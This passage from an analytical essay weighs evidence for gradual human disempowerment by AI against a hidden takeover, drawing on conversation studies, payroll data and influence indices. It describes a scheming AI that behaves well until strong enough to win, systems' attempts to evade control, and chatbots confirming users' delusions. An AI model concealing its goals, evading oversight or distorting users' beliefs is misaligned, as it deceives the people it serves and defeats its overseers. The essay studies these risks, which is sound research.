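| Effect of protecting one system | Little, unless it keeps AI away from weapons, networks or its own controls | Protecting the need for labour protects the rest; protecting only the media does little | Slows the loss elsewhere, but pressure from the other systems wears the protection down |
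| Reversibility | Almost none afterwards | Influence returns if institutions need people's work again | Possible early; later, people must repair several systems together |

The order of events is the easiest of these to observe. Chin separates the first-order effects of AI, such as mass unemployment, from second-order effects, such as the political instability that unemployment causes. If people lose jobs first and political influence a few years later, that would give the one-root account some support, although reinforcing erosion could also start with jobs. The reverse order would be more informative. If AI reduced citizens' influence in a country before it had replaced many workers there, that would be a serious problem for the one-root account.

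Comparisons between countries can mislead because countries affect one another. A state that kept its workers in their jobs might still get most of its entertainment and news from AI systems built abroad. Its citizens might then lose influence because of economic changes in other countries, and a researcher could mistake this for an independent cultural cause. Jedlička expects AI to spread at different speeds under different political systems, which would at least give researchers more variation to study.

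When a government protects one system, researchers can watch what happens to the others, which is the closest they can get to an experiment. But governments that protect jobs probably already have strong unions and attentive voters, which would help people keep their influence even without the law. The best evidence would come from comparing similar regions of one country where only some had the protection, perhaps because a court struck it down in the others.

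Evidence about reversibility may come too late to be useful. Nobody can show that a loss is permanent until people have tried to reverse it and failed. Attempts to reverse smaller losses would provide earlier evidence. If cities that had automated their planning offices tried to bring back human planners, researchers could record how long it took, what it cost, and whether it was harder for cities that had waited longer.

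### The takeover that leaves no trace

A hidden takeover attempt may give no warning. In Bostrom's account, a system with bad goals behaves well until it is strong enough to win, so we would see years of good behaviour whether or not the danger was real.

Suppose a scheming system has a 20 per cent chance of giving itself away in its first few years. Seeing no sign of one would then be 80 per cent likely if such a system existed, and certain if it didn't, assuming no false alarms. The ratio is 5 to 4 against there being such a system, or about one decibel. According to Fairfield and Charman, the statistician I. J. Good regarded one decibel as about the smallest change in confidence that people can judge reliably.

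Better detection would change this. If inspectors could catch 95 per cent of scheming systems, a clean record would shift the odds against scheming by a factor of 20. The value of a clean record therefore depends almost entirely on how good the tests are, so anyone who cites one as reassurance should say how likely the tests were to find a problem.

Accounts in which people lose influence slowly are easier to test, because the loss should show up in wages, laws and habits long before it is complete. If AI took over much of the economy and people's influence stayed the same for a decade, that would count heavily against gradual disempowerment but hardly at all against a hidden takeover. The takeover account would then look better by comparison, but partly because little evidence could have counted against it.

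Warnings complicate both kinds of test. If people resist AI because of a forecast, as some did in 2026, the predicted harm may never appear. Critics would take its absence as evidence that the forecast was wrong, while supporters would take it as evidence that the warning worked. Researchers could tell which explanation was right only by looking at places that took no precautions.

### Disempowerment in conversations

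The largest direct measurement so far concerns individual people. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from a week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic at the time. Their co-authors, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*.

They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that the person has false beliefs, makes value judgements that aren't really their own, or acts against their own values. A transcript rarely shows what somebody truly values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. A conversation has severe potential if, for example, the chatbot confirms a user's delusion that the government is plotting against them, or the user hands over many of their decisions to the chatbot.

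One AI model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one rated the rest from "none" to "severe". More than 95 per cent of the stronger model's ratings were within one level of a person's. That is a lenient standard on a four-level scale, because it counts "moderate" as a match for "severe".

Severe potential to distort a user's view of reality was the most common severe problem, appearing in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076 per cent). At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million daily conversations would have 76,000 such conversations each day. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but fewer than 1 per cent of those about software, which made up about 40 per cent of all use.

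The researchers also found signs of actual harm. In about one conversation in 2,000, a user seemed to have adopted a distorted belief, and in about one in 5,600, a user had acted against their own values. Some had sent messages the chatbot wrote and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Both rates are probably underestimates, because people who regret following a chatbot's advice don't always go back and tell it.

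Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. This trend comes from conversations on which users chose to give feedback, so it may reflect a change in who gives feedback. Sharma and colleagues say they don't know the cause. They also found that users gave conversations with moderate or severe potential a thumbs-up more often than average.

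This evidence hardly bears on the takeover account, since an AI system could plot against people whether or not they relied on it for personal advice. It bears slightly on whether disempowerment has one root cause or several routes. People who let a chatbot write their love letters do so without pressure from an employer, and they seem to like the result. If people willingly give up their own judgement where no job is at stake, culture could be a separate route. But these cases make up a fraction of one per cent of conversations and mostly concern private life, so they fall far short of showing a society that has handed its culture to machines.

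The study's definition of disempowerment limits it more than its numbers do. Sharma and colleagues explicitly separate situational disempowerment from whether the world matches a person's values. By their measure, a citizen would be fully empowered if she fully understood that her vote no longer mattered, sincerely regretted it, and acted on her values in every way still open to her. Kulveit and colleagues would call her disempowered, but no number of transcripts would show it.

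The researchers suggest that before AI competes with people directly, people who use AI will compete with people who don't. If the AI users work faster but their work reflects their values less faithfully, competition could fill the economy and culture with such work. To test this, someone would have to compare what people produce with and without AI and check which succeeds.

### Jobs for young workers

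The best evidence on whether institutions still need people's labour comes from payrolls. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from ADP, an American payroll company, covering 3.5 to 5 million workers a month up to June 2026. They ranked occupations by how many of their tasks AI could help with or take over.

They found no widespread loss of jobs. Employment in their sample grew by about 6 per cent between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026. It grew by about 4 per cent even in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI.

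Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 per cent in the rest, a relative fall of about 19 per cent in the exposed occupations. Older workers showed no comparable gap. Companies mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. Employment fell where people used AI to do tasks for them and was flat or rising where they used it to help with their own work.

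Brynjolfsson and colleagues present these as descriptive facts, not as proof that AI was the cause. Exposed and unexposed occupations had already diverged at times before ChatGPT, particularly around the pandemic. The gap also shrinks when the researchers allow for how much education each occupation requires, and it is smaller in national surveys. Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026) called the AI explanation flawed in response to an earlier version of the study, which put the relative decline at 16 per cent. Higher interest rates, which discourage hiring, are one alternative explanation. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap kept widening long after rates peaked.

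Evidence from other countries is mixed. The Banque de France reported in October 2026 that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, with no discernible fall in total employment. The French treasury (DG Trésor) also sees signs of a slowdown for young workers, but its *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) concludes that researchers can't yet determine AI's total effect, and warns that some companies blame AI for redundancies they made for other reasons. In Ireland, a government report that Gizmodo quotes found that adjustment had come mainly through "changes in hiring and entry".

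Canada fits the pattern less well. In Statistics Canada's *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (2026), Mehdi and Frenette found that employment had generally grown up to December 2025, regardless of how exposed an occupation was to AI. They could not separate the effect of AI from those of the pandemic's aftermath, rapid demographic change and trade tensions with the United States. MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* describes another study from the agency, released in November, which found that hiring of young people had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI. But the Bank of Canada reports that unemployed people from highly exposed occupations increasingly struggle to find work.

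Even if AI had caused the whole American gap, the finding would be about equally likely under the one-root and several-routes accounts, because AI replaces workers in both. The same is true of the falling labour share in the worked example. The finding mainly helps to show whether AI has begun to replace people at all, and it seems that it may have begun to do so in entry-level jobs in some professions.

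The absence of widespread job losses is more useful than the gap because it allows a hoop test. In the one-root account, people lose their political influence after institutions stop needing their work. As of mid-2026, employers still needed nearly everyone they had needed before. Nobody has measured how much influence citizens had lost to AI by then, but if the loss was already large, job losses could hardly be the reason.

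### Use and dependence

Surveys of AI use are weak evidence of dependence on it. In the third quarter of 2026, Gallup found that 53 per cent of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16 per cent used it daily. Using a Banque de France survey of some 7,000 companies, Genre and Parpais report that two thirds of French firms with 20 or more employees used generative AI at the start of 2026, mainly in support functions.

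AI use is also uneven. Statistics Canada's *Workplace artificial intelligence use* (2026) reports that 37 per cent of workers with a university degree had used generative AI in the previous year, compared with 7 per cent of those with no more than a high-school diploma. The heaviest users are therefore people with more influence than average. These figures are consistent with those people being the first to lose influence, by delegating their judgement to AI, but also with their gaining influence because AI makes them more productive.

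Dependence is the loss people would suffer if they had to stop using AI. In November 2026, the Republican chairs of two US House committees warned about a case of it. They reported that American companies, including Airbnb and DoorDash, were adopting Chinese AI models because they were cheap and easy to customise. The chairs called this a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years.

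Fairfield and Charman advise treating a statement like this as evidence that a particular source said it, without assuming it is true. The chairs wanted to bar Chinese models from federal contracts and sensitive infrastructure, so they had a reason to stress how hard the models would be to remove. They might well have said so even if removal would take only months. Their warning is weak evidence until someone measures how long a company takes to make the change.

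Even if they are right, they are describing dependence on a supplier. Most companies that removed a Chinese model would replace it with an American one, and people would do no more of the work than before. The weeks in 2026 when the American government forced Anthropic to suspend two of its models are a limited test for the same reason, because customers could switch to other AI systems. Researchers would learn more from offices that switched off all their AI tools for a week and recorded which decisions people could still make, how long they took and how many mistakes they made. Hospitals already practise working without their computers in case of a cyberattack.

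High dependence would make a loss of control harder to reverse under every account. It would be evidence for the slow accounts over a takeover only if it also grew steadily as people lost their skills.

### Measuring influence itself

Conversations, jobs and AI use are easier to measure than influence, but several writers have proposed indices that come closer to measuring it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* scores human agency from 0 to 1, but a researcher scoring a real country would still have to decide what to count. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of the economy separately from the shares of labour and capital, the share of major company decisions that AI makes, how much popular media it produces, and how complicated laws have become.

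Measures of how much AI does may be a poor guide to who is in charge. If AI drove every bus in a city, its share of transport would be close to 100 per cent, but if residents could still vote out the council that set the routes, they would have lost no influence over the routes. A useful index would have to record whether outcomes change when people's preferences change.

In 2014 the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page published a study of how much different groups influence American policy. For 1,779 policy changes proposed between 1981 and 2002, they compared what average citizens, rich citizens and organised interest groups wanted with what the government did. Once they allowed for the wishes of the rich and the interest groups, the views of average citizens had almost no separate effect. Critics replied that average and rich Americans agree on most issues, so average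 citizens often got what they wanted anyway.

The study covers years when AI had no part in government. Anyone who first measured political influence in 2030 and found it close to zero might blame AI for something that was already true in 1990. To avoid this mistake, researchers need the same measurements from before AI spread, for many countries, but few countries have opinion surveys that go back far enough.

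The critics' reply matters for AI too, because people can get what they want without having caused it, for example when the goals of a company or an AI system happen to match theirs. During a comfortable period of relative disempowerment, surveys would show that citizens were satisfied and that governments seemed to respect their wishes. Influence is visible only in disagreements, so a researcher would have to collect cases in which the public wanted one thing and the companies, officials or AI systems running an institution pursued another, and count how often the public got its way.

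No data exist on how much political influence people have where their labour is still needed but AI has entered the state and the media, although this observation did the most to separate the accounts in the example. There are also no estimates of how strongly losses in one system affect the others, which would show whether erosion reinforces itself or dies out. Brynjolfsson and colleagues publish and update a set of economic indicators, but no comparable series tracks how responsive governments are or how much of what people read comes from machines. To find out which loss came first, researchers would need all three kinds of data for the same places and years.

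Companies hold much of the other missing evidence. Sharma and colleagues could study Claude because Anthropic gave them access. Nobody has published a comparable analysis of the other large chatbots, whose users and habits may differ. Developers also know the most about their systems' attempts to evade control. If they report only some of these attempts, outsiders can't tell whether a year without reports had no attempts or only undisclosed ones.

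Researchers studying AI can record their predictions before the outcome is known, whereas historians already know how Rome ended when they choose which evidence to emphasise. Kulveit and his critics could, for example, each publish the probability they give to governments responding less to public opinion by 2030 in countries where employment has held up. Tom Davidson expects people to notice and correct such a loss, so he would presumably give a much lower probability than Kulveit. If their probabilities were nearly the same, they would know before anyone collected the data that this was the wrong thing to measure to test their disagreement.
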